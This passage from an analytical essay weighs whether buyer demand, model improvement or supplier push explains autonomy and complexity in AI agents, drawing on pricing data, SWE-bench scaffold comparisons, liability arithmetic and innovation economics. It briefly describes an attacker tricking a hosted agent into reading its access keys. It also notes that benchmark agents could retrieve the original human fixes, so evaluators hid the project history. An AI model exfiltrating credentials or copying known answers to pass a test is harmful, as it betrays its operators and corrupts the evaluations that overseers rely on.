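If buyers refuse capability they don't need, they should choose cheaper models once those are good enough, and some large companies do. A joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that American businesses are increasingly adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarizes the reasons as low price, easy customization and good performance. For example, Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts.

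The committees picked three companies as illustrations, so their findings don't show how common the practice is. They also attribute some of the low price to Chinese state support, which allows developers to keep operating at heavy losses. If so, demand alone doesn't explain why these models are popular. A company that customizes and runs its own model also takes on engineering work it could have left to a supplier, so it may be accepting a more complicated system in return for a lower price.

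Broader data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between hundreds of models by changing one line of text. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found that open models there cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores. Yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of the tokens in December 2025, down from 45% in August. Buyers may value qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability, privacy or customer support.

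Most buyers also used models less capable than the best available. On an index where the best model scored above 0.7, models scoring about 0.6 or less handled nine-tenths of tokens in December 2025. But the median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during the year, while the average price per token stayed roughly constant. As capability became cheaper, buyers put much of the savings into better models instead of lowering their bills. This is hard to reconcile with the view that buyers need a fixed level of capability that models have already passed.

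The pattern differs greatly by use. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) estimated how much a model's share of use rises with its capability, holding price and several other characteristics constant. They measured capability in standard deviations, a unit based on how much models differ from one another. The table converts their estimates for April 2024 to May 2025 into multiples.

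| Use | Effect of one standard deviation more capability on a model's share | Time for a leading model to lose half its share of that use |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 21 times | 9 weeks |
| Technology | 8 times | 14 weeks |
| Translation | 6 times | No measurable decline |
| Legal | 5 times | 22 weeks |
| Trivia | 1.7 times | 37 weeks |

Programmers abandon a model within weeks when a better one appears, while people who build trivia applications seem to respond very little. The estimate for trivia is so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Estimates that include data up to October 2026 are lower for every use, but programming still has the highest. Overshooting therefore looks plausible for trivia and perhaps translation, but implausible for programming, which makes up about half of the traffic that OpenRouter has classified by purpose.

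Economists summarize buyers' response to price as an elasticity, the percentage change in sales for each 1% change in price. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at about −1.1 for companies selling access to the same open model, so a company that cut its price by 10% would sell about 12% more. The estimate measures how readily buyers switch suppliers when the product is identical. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can automatically send requests to cheaper suppliers. Demirer and colleagues expect a smaller response when the price of AI as a whole changes, at least in the short run.

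Zhang and colleagues estimated a price elasticity of about −0.7 for choices between different models. Taken at face value, their figures imply that a model would have to become about 50 times cheaper to gain as many users as it would from one standard deviation more capability. But they warn that their estimate of the price effect is probably too small, because expensive models may have advantages that the data don't capture. An elasticity weaker than −1 also conflicts with their account of profitable pricing, since sellers could then increase revenue by raising prices. If the price effect were about three times as large, a model would only need to become about four times cheaper for the same gain.

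OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who want to be able to switch, so they probably react more strongly to both price and capability than a large company with a long contract. *State of AI* (2026), another study of the same marketplace, suggests that some of them ignore price because a few dollars of AI use is trivial if it saves a programmer an hour. Hobbyists and people running high-volume automated jobs are much more sensitive to cost.

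These figures don't measure demand for autonomy, because a programmer might want a more capable model either to leave it working alone for an hour or to get better suggestions while doing the work. The figures also don't measure demand for more elaborate scaffolds, since OpenRouter sells access to models and its customers build the software around them.

### The cost of maintaining AI software

Builders have their own reasons to avoid complexity. When programmers take a shortcut, they call the work they postpone technical debt, and it makes every later change slower. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), written at Google, applied the idea to systems that learn from data. The paper warned that such systems are quick to build but often bring "massive ongoing maintenance costs".

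They described several ways this happens. For example, a model might predict late payment from a customer's past invoices, industry and location. If the accounts department starts recording part payments differently, the meaning of one input changes, and retraining then alters how much weight the model gives to all the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "changing anything changes everything", and it is an extreme case of how connections between parts slow improvement.

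Problems also arise when people use the model's output without telling its programmers. If the sales team begins to offer discounts only to customers with good scores, a programmer who later improves the model will unknowingly change who gets a discount. The model can also influence its own training data. If the firm sends early reminders to customers who the model predicts will pay late, some will pay on time because of the reminder. The next version, trained on those payments, will rate these customers as reliable, and the firm may stop sending the reminders that led them to pay on time.

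Sculley and colleagues suggested that a mature machine learning system might be at most 5% machine learning code, with the rest mainly moving data between general-purpose packages. Code from old experiments also accumulates. Their example is Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because outdated experimental code started running again. Gwern attributes the same losses to trading that was too fast for anyone to step in, which is compatible with their explanation.

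Competition can make this debt worse. Engineers often add an input that improves accuracy only slightly, and the company then has to maintain it for years. Sculley and colleagues recommended regularly testing the effect of removing each input, and rewarding engineers as much for deleting things as for improving accuracy. They drew on experience and did not measure the costs, so we can't tell from their account how often the extra accuracy was worth having. Taking on this debt can be sensible for a company that can afford the maintenance, and Google has made a great deal of money from complicated prediction systems.

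A company that rents a language model avoids some of these problems because it doesn't train the model or maintain the training data, but it depends on a model that someone else replaces. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a model version after a median of sixteen months. Instructions that work well with one version may work less well with the next, so the company has to test its software again after each replacement. A team of agents needs more of this testing than a single agent, because a change in one agent can affect the others.

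### The advice to start simple

Anthropic gave developers similar advice in *Building Effective Agents* (December 2024). It recommended looking for the simplest solution and adding complexity only when it demonstrably improves the results. It said that one request to a model, with relevant documents and a few examples, would be enough for many applications. Anthropic also reported that the customers with the most successful agents had mostly used simple patterns instead of complicated frameworks.

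The guide distinguishes workflows, in which prewritten code determines the sequence of steps, from agents, in which the model decides what to do next. An invoicing workflow, for example, could always read the contract, calculate the amount, and draft the invoice, in that order. Anthropic considered workflows more suitable for predictable tasks and agents for tasks whose steps nobody can list beforehand. Agents usually cost more and take longer, and their errors can compound.

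Later guidance also recommended simplicity. OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) advised developers to get as much as they could from a single agent before adding others. In *Effective Context Engineering for AI Agents* (September 2025), Anthropic expected "do the simplest thing that works" to remain its best advice as models improved.

Both companies sell tokens, and elaborate systems use more of them, so in this respect the advice goes against their immediate interests. But it also encourages customers to rely on the model and buy less software from other companies. The advice is better evidence of what builders find workable than of what their customers will pay for.

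The advice limits design complexity more than autonomy. Anthropic describes a typical agent as little more than a model that uses tools in a loop, using the result of each action to choose the next. A workflow with a dozen fixed steps and several checks can have far more hand-written code than such an agent. For a hard task, the simplest design may therefore leave most decisions to the model.

### Bounded services instead of a general agent

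Drexler made a broader case against autonomy in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He starts from the tasks people give AI, such as translating a document, designing a component or diagnosing an illness. Each calls for a definite product within limited time and resources. A system built for one of these tasks needs no goals beyond finishing it. Developers can build another system for the next task, and AI can automate more and more of that development.

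If this continues, the services could eventually cover nearly everything people want done, including creating new services. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services". Together, the services would be as capable as a general agent, but no single system among them would have to pursue long-term goals of its own. In medical research, one of his examples, people would choose the disease and decide whether to use the treatment, and AI systems could do much of the research in between without first being given a complete definition of human welfare.

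Airbnb's use of Qwen partly fits Drexler's argument. The underlying model can write poems and computer programs, but Airbnb uses one version for support conversations and another to summarize cases, so each service is bounded even though the model is general. Drexler's argument requires only bounded services, so the success of general-purpose models since 2019 does not refute it. That success does weaken his expectation that developers would meet new needs mainly by building new specialized systems, since they can often give the same model different instructions.

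Combining services is a more serious difficulty. In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that separate services could match a unified agent at long, open-ended work such as running a company. Someone or something has to decide which service to use, pass the results along and notice when the overall plan is failing. If people do this, they become the bottleneck Gwern described. If software does it, the combined system begins to resemble the agent Drexler hoped to avoid.

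Drexler's arrangement would probably also have many more parts than a single agent. Specialized services need interfaces, and each interface can break. He is therefore arguing against open-ended autonomy rather than complexity, and a buyer who wanted simplicity above all might prefer a general agent.

### Control, errors and liability

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that businesses will insist on control because poorly controlled AI will be too error-prone to make business sense. They do not expect people to watch every action, since control could also come from audits, monitoring, limits on what a system can access and designs that fail safely. They think a growing share of human jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it.

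Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is most convincing when the company that uses the AI also suffers from its mistakes. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the firm loses its own money and will soon want better controls. But if an agent leaks a customer's private information, most of the harm may fall on the customer, so the firm has less reason to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that markets will not be enough everywhere, and want regulation to strengthen companies' incentives to keep people in control.

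Liability is one way to do this, because it makes the firm pay for harm to others. Suppose that leaving an AI unchecked saves a firm an amount *S* per job. If *p* is the chance of a serious error, *L* is the firm's own loss from one, *H* is the harm to other people and φ is the share of that harm the firm expects to pay for, then removing the check is profitable only when

S > p × (L + φH)

Take the $20 saving from the earlier five-step job, and suppose an error costs the firm $500 and other people $50,000. The table shows the expected cost of errors per job.

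| Share of others' harm that the firm pays for | 1 serious error in 1,000 jobs | 1 serious error in 10,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.50 | $0.05 |
| 20% | $10.50 | $1.05 |
| All | $50.50 | $5.05 |

At one error per thousand jobs, the firm would remove the check if it expected to pay for less than 39% of the harm to others, and keep it otherwise. The law can therefore change the demand for autonomy even if the technology and what customers want stay the same.

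How much companies will have to pay is still uncertain. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over its agents' conduct, alleging inadequate safeguards. Companies can also be liable for systems with very little autonomy. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only gave information, so limiting an AI to advice doesn't remove the risk. However, an agent that can spend money or delete records has more ways to cause harm.

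### What happens as the costs fall

People who expect firms to choose autonomy eventually can accept nearly all of these points and reply that the costs are temporary. In the last column of the table, the expected cost of errors is below $20 even for a firm that pays for all the harm. A tenfold improvement in reliability makes it profitable to remove the check under any liability rule in the example. Checking and maintenance may also become cheaper as AI systems learn to test software, find unused code and rewrite old connections. On this view, errors and liability determine when firms will stop supervising AI but have little influence on whether they will.

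This is a strong reply for frequent, similar tasks such as invoicing. It is weaker where the stakes grow along with reliability. A firm that trusts an agent with $500 invoices may next give it $50,000 contracts. If *p* falls tenfold while the losses grow a hundredfold, the expected cost per job rises tenfold. People could then continue supervising indefinitely, shifting their attention from routine decisions to the more important ones they begin to delegate.

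Firms also need evidence that a system has become reliable enough. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3*n* trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in *n*. To establish a rate below 1 in 10,000, a firm would have to check about 30,000 invoices and find no serious errors. At 1,000 invoices a month, this would take two and a half years, and by then the developer would probably have retired the model version the firm was testing.

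A supplier with a hundred such customers could collect the same number of invoices in about nine days. Its record would be useful to a new customer only if that customer's invoices were similar and the existing customers had noticed and reported errors. For rare decisions, such as whether to buy another company, even a large supplier is unlikely to have 30,000 comparable cases.

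## The argument that complexity moves into the model

Builders who keep their designs small still have to satisfy customers who want more capable products. They can do this by switching to a larger or better-trained model and deleting the code that made up for the old model's weaknesses. Demand for capability then makes the model more complex and the scaffold simpler. This idea is older than language models. Its best-known statement is a short essay by Rich Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, the training of systems by reward.

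### Sutton's lesson about hand-built knowledge

Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that, over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computation have done far better than methods that rely on human knowledge. He attributed this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to treat the amount available to them as fixed, which makes adding their own expertise one of the few ways to get better results. But over slightly longer than a typical project, computation becomes far cheaper, and systems that can use more of it move ahead.

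His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves, which disappointed researchers who had tried to write programs that understood chess as people do. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, entrants that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation.

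Sutton was writing about hand-built knowledge, not about complexity in general. Deep Blue was a complicated machine, with special chips that recognized about 8,000 features of a chess position. Sutton considered the contents of minds endlessly complex, and he wanted researchers to build in only general methods, such as search and learning, that could find this complexity. A system built on his advice may be more complicated than its predecessor, even though people wrote less of it.

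The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He argued that human design had not disappeared, because people still chose the structure of the learning system. For example, engineers designed image-recognition networks to identify an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks also wanted to count the total cost of a solution, including the data and electricity for training.

Sutton's claim is about the long run, and he accepted that built-in knowledge helps at first. A company selling a product this year might sensibly build in knowledge that will be useless in two years. Whether this is worthwhile depends partly on how soon the knowledge becomes useless, which is best documented for coding agents.

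### Three designs for repairing software

SWE-bench, a 2023 test, gives an AI a real problem report from a software project and checks whether the AI's code change passes the project's tests. Early agents needed a lot of help. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, gave the model special commands for finding, viewing and editing files, and an editor that rejected changes with syntax errors. With these tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the test, at about $1.70 per solved problem. With only an ordinary command line, the same model solved 11%.

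*Agentless* (2024) replaced the model's freedom to choose its next step with three fixed stages. In localization, the model narrows its search from files to functions or lines. In repair, it writes several candidate changes, called patches. In validation, the system runs the project's existing tests and a new test that the model wrote to reproduce the problem, then submits the patch that ranks highest. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32% of the same 300 problems at an average cost of $0.70.

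Agentless avoided an agent's open-ended loop, but people had planned its whole sequence of work, so it contained more human knowledge about how to fix software. *PatchPilot* (2025) distinguishes between coding systems in the same way that Anthropic distinguishes workflows from agents. It also notes that, because the sequence is fixed, Agentless cannot go back and look for the fault elsewhere if every patch fails validation. The human plan was still the better choice with the models of 2024.

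The team behind SWE-agent went in the opposite direction in 2025 with mini-SWE-agent, whose core is a loop of about 100 lines of code. As Gulati (2025) describes in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, the program prompts the model for an action, extracts a command from the reply, runs it in the command line and sends the result back to the model, repeating this until the task is complete. It has no special commands for searching or editing. With Claude Sonnet 4, the loop scored 65% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that people had checked for fairness. The project's own page, *mini-swe-agent*, reports 74% with the later Gemini 3 Pro.

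These scores show that a strong model can now do well with the bare command line that had held GPT-4 Turbo back. They do not show that the shorter design is better, because they come from different sets of problems and different models. The loop is short partly because the command line already provides many programs for searching, editing and testing. Those programs contain far more than 100 lines of code, but other people wrote and maintain them.

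Through training, a model can learn part of a hand-written procedure. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes models from the chipmaker Nvidia, keeps the three stages of Agentless but simplifies the search for the fault, so that the model can use more of its reasoning for the repair. Reinforcement learning then rewards good patches. A programmer no longer has to specify how to get from a suspicious file to the faulty line, because the model learns to do it.

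### Plain scaffolds and commercial products in 2026

SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, for the default view of its Verified results. This makes models easier to compare, but the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that giving every model the same instructions doesn't measure the quality of different scaffolds. Even if a minimal scaffold is best for comparing models, it may not be the best product.

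METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared its own general scaffolds with two commercial products. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes half of the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and in ReAct, a plain loop in which the agent acts, sees the result and repeats. It ran GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, which uses separate model instances to suggest a strategy, propose actions and rate those actions before each step.

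To allow for chance, METR repeatedly drew random samples from its results and recalculated the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its result.

Codex is a simple loop and Triframe has more parts, so the Codex comparison does not favor simplicity. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct and GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so the best amount of structure may depend on the model. METR also ran its tasks without a person involved, whereas customers usually check in on both products. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, although no user was present.

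The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, found a clearer advantage for Codex on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test with 731 public problems. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line.

| Model | Command line only | Codex | Advantage of Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 points |
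| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 points |

The older GPT-5 gained about 25 points from Codex. Stronger models therefore benefited less from the commercial scaffold, as expected if complexity moves into the model. With the command line alone, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 roughly matched or exceeded the scores Anthropic had reported.

However, OpenAI has optimized Codex for its own models, so part of the gap may come from the models' familiarity with particular tools rather than the amount of structure. With the bare command line, agents could also find the original programmers' repairs in a project's history or download them, so CAIS had to hide the history and block access to the code-sharing site GitHub.

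### How a useful part becomes a burden

Anthropic explained in March 2026 why its engineers remove parts of scaffolds. Each part reflects an assumption that the model cannot do something alone, and a new model can make that assumption false. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take into account at once. Engineers changed the scaffold so that it cleared that text and started a fresh agent with notes on the work so far. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Opus 4.5 did not stop early, so the resets became "dead weight".

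A hypothetical reviewer shows how a part can become harmful as well as unnecessary. Suppose that an agent completes a job correctly with probability *p*, and that a second agent repairs 60% of its failures but spoils 2% of its good results. The reviewer changes the success rate by

0.6 × (1 − p) − 0.02 × p

If the first agent succeeds 70% of the time, the reviewer adds 16.6 percentage points. At 90% it adds 4.2, and above about 97% it does more harm than good, even if it is free. But if customers respond to a better model by bringing harder jobs, on which it again succeeds 70% of the time, the reviewer again adds 16.6 points. A better model therefore allows a simpler scaffold for a fixed job, but may not for customers whose jobs get harder as fast as the model improves.

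Prithvi Rajasekaran, the engineer who wrote Anthropic's March account, saw both effects while building a system that writes whole applications. One agent turned a short request into a detailed specification, another wrote the program one feature at a time, and a third tested it and reported faults. Rajasekaran first used Opus 4.5 to create a tool for making video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, according to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, but its game did not respond to the controls. The three-agent system produced a playable game in six hours for $200.

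When Opus 4.6 came out, Rajasekaran stopped dividing the work into features and moved the review to the end of the build. The programming agent then worked coherently for over two hours on a music program, and the whole build took about four hours and cost $124. The reviewer was no longer necessary for easier jobs, but it still found serious gaps in the music program, including a record button that did not record. Rajasekaran also kept the planning agent, because the system attempted less without it.

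These are one engineer's judgments of a few runs. The two programs were different, so the fall from $200 to $124 doesn't measure how much the simplification saved. An earlier version with many parts removed at once had failed to match the original system, so Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time. Rajasekaran concluded that the range of worthwhile designs moves rather than shrinks as models improve.

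*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports a larger cut in July, when Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's standing instructions for its newer models with no measurable loss on its coding tests. For instance, the old instructions limited code comments to one short line because earlier models often wrote incorrect ones. This rule was wrong for some complicated programs and could contradict the user's request. The new instructions tell the model to match the comments in the surrounding code. In the terms of McNerney and colleagues, deleting conflicting rules lowers design complexity by more than the number of deleted lines suggests.

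But some of the old material, such as detailed guidance on code review, only moved to separate files that the model opens when needed. Claude Code also gained tools, automatic memory and the ability to start agents that check work against a user's standards. The 80% figure describes only the standing instructions, and the product as a whole may have more parts than before.

A company that expects a better model can also decide not to build a component at all. Suppose a checking component for an invoicing agent costs $10,000 to build and $500 a month to maintain, and saves $3,000 a month. It pays for itself after four months. If a new model makes it unnecessary after three, the company loses $2,500, plus $500 a month until somebody notices that the component no longer helps.

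### New structure around better models

While engineers delete instructions, they are also running more agents at once. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* describes how the team of Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, had Opus 5 rewrite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, in another programming language. The only hand-written part was a one-sentence instruction, which thousands of agents working in parallel carried out in 11 days. Together, the agents formed a larger system than any of the scaffolds of 2024. Nobody has to maintain these agents after the job ends, but their owner still pays for the tokens, and someone has to judge whether the new program works.

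Other structure will probably be needed even as models improve. Cisco (2026), in slides about its employee assistant, Circuit, lists more than a dozen models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Circuit also connects to internal sources such as Outlook, Jira and the company's policy data. For each action by an agent, Cisco has to decide where to send the request and whether to trust it, and it records what happened. A more capable model would still need most of this, because it can't learn from training what is in today's email or which employees may read it.

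The engineer Addy Osmani argues in *Agent Harness Engineering* that each part of an agent harness should deliver a behavior the model cannot deliver alone. This suggests a useful way to sort the parts. Planning and review make up for limited ability, so a better model may take them over. File storage, web search and isolated environments for running code provide access or protection, which the model needs however capable it is.

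AI systems may need more protection as models become more capable. In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agent service, code that Claude wrote ran in the same environment as the passwords and access keys it needed. An attacker who tricked the model into reading them could have started new sessions without restrictions. Limiting what each key could do would have helped, but Anthropic thought this relied on an assumption about what the model could not do with a limited key, and models were becoming more capable. Its engineers instead moved the keys out of the model's reach, which required a separate store and an intermediary to use them on the agent's behalf.

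The same redesign separated the model's control loop from its working environment and from the log of its actions. The system then had more independent components, but it was simpler by McNerney and colleagues' measure of design complexity, because engineers could replace one component without disturbing the rest. A crash no longer destroyed a session, and the median wait for a first response fell by about 60% because sessions could begin before their working environment was ready.

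Building and maintaining all this is still largely human work. *HarnessX* (2026) describes most scaffolds as hand-made, with new ones needed for each model or task, and proposes software that assembles and revises them automatically. The blog post *Hidden Technical Debt of AI Systems* (leehanchung, 2026) warns that scaffolds accumulate the same kind of postponed maintenance that Sculley and colleagues described. It cites an OpenAI team whose hardest problems had shifted from writing the application to designing the agents' environment and controls.

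The Bun project and Circuit don't show how common large systems are, which would require a survey of agents in use. They also don't show whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent with the same budget, which would require a controlled experiment.

### A simple design around an opaque model

The scaffold is only part of the system, so even a small, readable one may not explain the system's mistakes. If Agentless submits a bad patch, an engineer can check the output of each stage to see whether the model chose the wrong file or wrote the wrong repair. If a larger model does everything in response to one request, the engineer has fewer intermediate outputs to check.

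Short instructions can also have unplanned effects. In Rajasekaran's experiments with website design, the grading criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality". This made the designs look more alike, which Rajasekaran had not fully anticipated. The phrase changed many features of the designs through connections inside the model that no engineer could inspect in advance.

Defenders of the simple design can reply that people rely on hidden complexity all the time. An accountant, for example, can use a computer without understanding the billions of transistors in its chip. Anthropic similarly compares its agent service to an operating system, in which the same command reads a file from a 1970s disk or a modern drive. But a programmer can rely on that command without testing every file because it has an exact specification, whereas a language model has no such specification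 for "prepare a correct invoice". How much the model's complexity burdens a buyer depends on how predictable its results are, because less predictable results need more checking.

### Telling a fall in complexity from a relocation

Any fair test has to keep the job the same, since harder jobs bring back parts that easier ones no longer need. It would then give the job to an older and a newer model, each with and without the part in question. The gain from the part is

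G = score with the part − score without it

If *G* is large for the older model and close to zero for the newer one, the newer model now does what the part did for the older one. Rajasekaran's account comes close to this comparison but does not report scores for all four combinations.

The CAIS results include all four, but they compare a small model with a large one instead of an old model with a new one, and the part is the whole of Codex. *G* is 14.7 points for GPT-5.4 nano and 4.2 for GPT-5.4. The small model in Codex scored 52.1%, slightly more than the 50.5% the large model scored with only a command line. A buyer could therefore reach about the same score by adding scaffold or by using a larger model, exchanging one kind of complexity for another. If a later model as small as nano reached that score with only the command line, total complexity would have fallen.

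The count also has to include suppliers' code. MacDonald observes in *Prompts to Pipelines v3* that in the summer of 2026, suppliers' products began to include the kind of agent-coordination software that serious teams had been writing for themselves. A firm that deletes its own version has a simpler program, but the total amount of structure may be unchanged. The firm can still be better off, because the supplier spreads the cost of maintenance over many customers. Buyers may therefore pay to move complexity elsewhere even when the total has not fallen.

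Measuring hours of human work would account for effort that counting a system's parts leaves out. A firm that replaced a five-stage invoicing workflow with one request to a larger model could record how long its staff spend changing the system, tracing errors and checking invoices, before and after the switch. If programmers saved ten hours a month but clerks spent ten more finding out why customers had received the wrong bills, the firm would have moved work from programmers to clerks without reducing the total.

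## The argument that suppliers push harder than buyers pull

The supply-push view is that AI companies shape the market more than their customers do. A firm that wants an invoicing agent, for example, has to choose from what those companies have decided to build. Economists argued about whether suppliers or buyers drive new technology long before AI agents existed, and much of the dispute was about what counts as evidence of demand.

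### Studies that found demand everywhere

By the 1970s, a series of studies had concluded that market demand was the main cause of innovation. Mowery and Rosenberg (1979), in *The influence of market demand upon innovation*, reviewed the most cited of them and judged many of their findings invalid. They objected mainly that most of the studies defined demand so broadly that it included other influences.

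*A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success* (Chidamber and Kon, 1993) reports that in a 1969 study by Myers and Marquis, market factors were the main reason for 45% of innovations, manufacturing for 30% and a technical opportunity for 21%. Myers and Marquis combined the first two and described three-quarters of the innovations as responses to demand. But manufacturing needs, such as a factory manager's wish to waste less steel, are not customer demand. Without the manufacturing cases, the share falls to 45%.

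Another well-known study, Project SAPPHO, compared successful innovations with failed ones and found that the successful firms had paid more attention to users' needs. Chidamber and Kon consider this close to a tautology, since a company that ignores its users is unlikely to succeed. The finding helps explain which products sell but does little to explain why anyone invented them. High-fructose corn syrup, for example, came out of medical research on how cells use energy, and food companies then bought it because it was cheaper than sugar.

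Mowery and Rosenberg thought an innovation needs both the technical knowledge to make it and a market, and they objected to explanations that relied on only one. Later researchers largely agreed. According to *Pushes and pulls* (2013), a history of the demand-pull idea, demand pull survived as one part of models with many causes and then disappeared as a separate theory.

### What would count as autonomy that nobody demanded

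Arguments about AI often use "demand" just as loosely. If the word covers any wish for less work, buyers have demanded every autonomous product ever made. People wanted less work in 2005 too, so this wish cannot explain why companies started buying AI agents twenty years later.

Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test, a demonstrable shift in the demand curve, which shows how much people would buy at each price. Suppose that 1,000 firms would pay $40 a month for an invoicing agent and 3,000 would pay $20. The number of customers can triple in two ways:

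| | Monthly price | Customers | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $40 | 1,000 | $40,000 |
| The agent becomes cheaper to run | $20 | 3,000 | $60,000 |
| Clerks' wages rise, so more firms want the agent | $40 | 3,000 | $120,000 |

Only the last row shows a shift in demand. In the row above it, firms want what they wanted before, but the supplier's progress has made it affordable. This probably explains much of the recent growth in AI use, because a given level of capability has become much cheaper.

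The test is strict enough to miss some real effects of demand. A steady, unmet demand for a cure can motivate researchers for decades without shifting at all. The test also does not separate autonomy from the other things an agent offers. For that, the useful quantity is

D = (price a buyer would pay for the version that acts) − (price for the version that asks first)

where both versions use the same model. If *D* is zero or negative for most buyers and suppliers sell mainly the version that acts, nobody demanded the extra autonomy. Automatic sending that a company adds to every subscription could be a case of this. If *D* is positive, there is demand for autonomy, although the reason for it may have little to do with better or cheaper work.

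### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI developers and their customers both focus too much on replacing people. He contrasts automation, in which a machine takes over what a worker does, with augmentation, in which it enables the worker to do something new. Workers whose jobs are automated lose bargaining power. The trap in the title is that they may then be unable to get a share of the gains or change the system that took their power away.

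Brynjolfsson thinks three groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the task is possible and useful, which makes it a convenient project for a graduate student. Managers like to replace a person with a machine at a single task because they can measure the result without reorganizing the business. Policymakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021, the top federal tax rate in the United States was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains.

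He also argues that automation is often the less valuable choice. If Jeff Bezos had put robot cashiers in bookshops, he would have cut costs a little. Amazon instead changed how people find and buy books. Similarly, machines that did all the work of ancient Greece would have given the Greeks free time and plenty of clay pots, but no modern medicine.

These examples make it plausible that augmentation can create more value, but they don't measure how much today's companies favor automation. Only the part about researchers is clearly a claim about supply. A manager who prefers automation because it is easy to measure or has a tax advantage is still a buyer willing to pay for it.

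### Taxes, wages and research goals

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, has tried to identify the causes of excess automation and estimate its cost. In a 2021 article for the IMF, *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, he wrote that American labor had faced an effective tax rate of more than 25% for forty years. In earlier work with Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he put the rate on equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reforms.

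As a simplified example of such a gap, suppose a worker wants $100 after tax to do a job, and a machine can do it for $110 before tax. If taxes take 25% of what the firm pays for labor and 5% of what it pays for machines, the worker costs the firm $133 and the machine $116, so the firm buys the machine even though it uses up more resources. At these rates, the machine could cost up to about 27% more than the worker, excluding tax, and the firm would still save money by buying it. However, a firm that rents AI by the token isn't buying equipment, so it would benefit only if the developer passed on its own tax savings.

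Wages can have a similar effect. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2026) study workers who earn more than they could elsewhere, a surplus called a rent. For example, a technician might earn $50 an hour when their next-best job pays $35. A machine that does the same work for $45 saves the employer $5 an hour, but the technician loses $15, so the two together are $10 worse off. Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation aimed at such rents offset 60% to 90% of automation's productivity gains.

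That estimate covers the decades before language models and depends on the structure of the economic model behind it. If the same motive applies to AI agents, some firms will pay for autonomy because it makes experienced staff easier to replace. *D* would be positive for these firms, so this motive is evidence of inefficient demand rather than supply push.

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026), by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, makes a stronger case for supply push. It gives two reasons why developers might neglect tools that make workers' skills more valuable. One is that leading AI companies already know how to build and sell automation software, and start-ups that hope to sell to those companies follow them. The other is that the AI field treats artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that exceeds all human abilities, as its highest goal.

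OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI began selling access to its models two years later, so a major supplier had chosen autonomy as a goal before it had customers to ask for it. The goal did not fully determine its products, though, since ChatGPT began by answering questions, and OpenAI added agents once it had many paying users.

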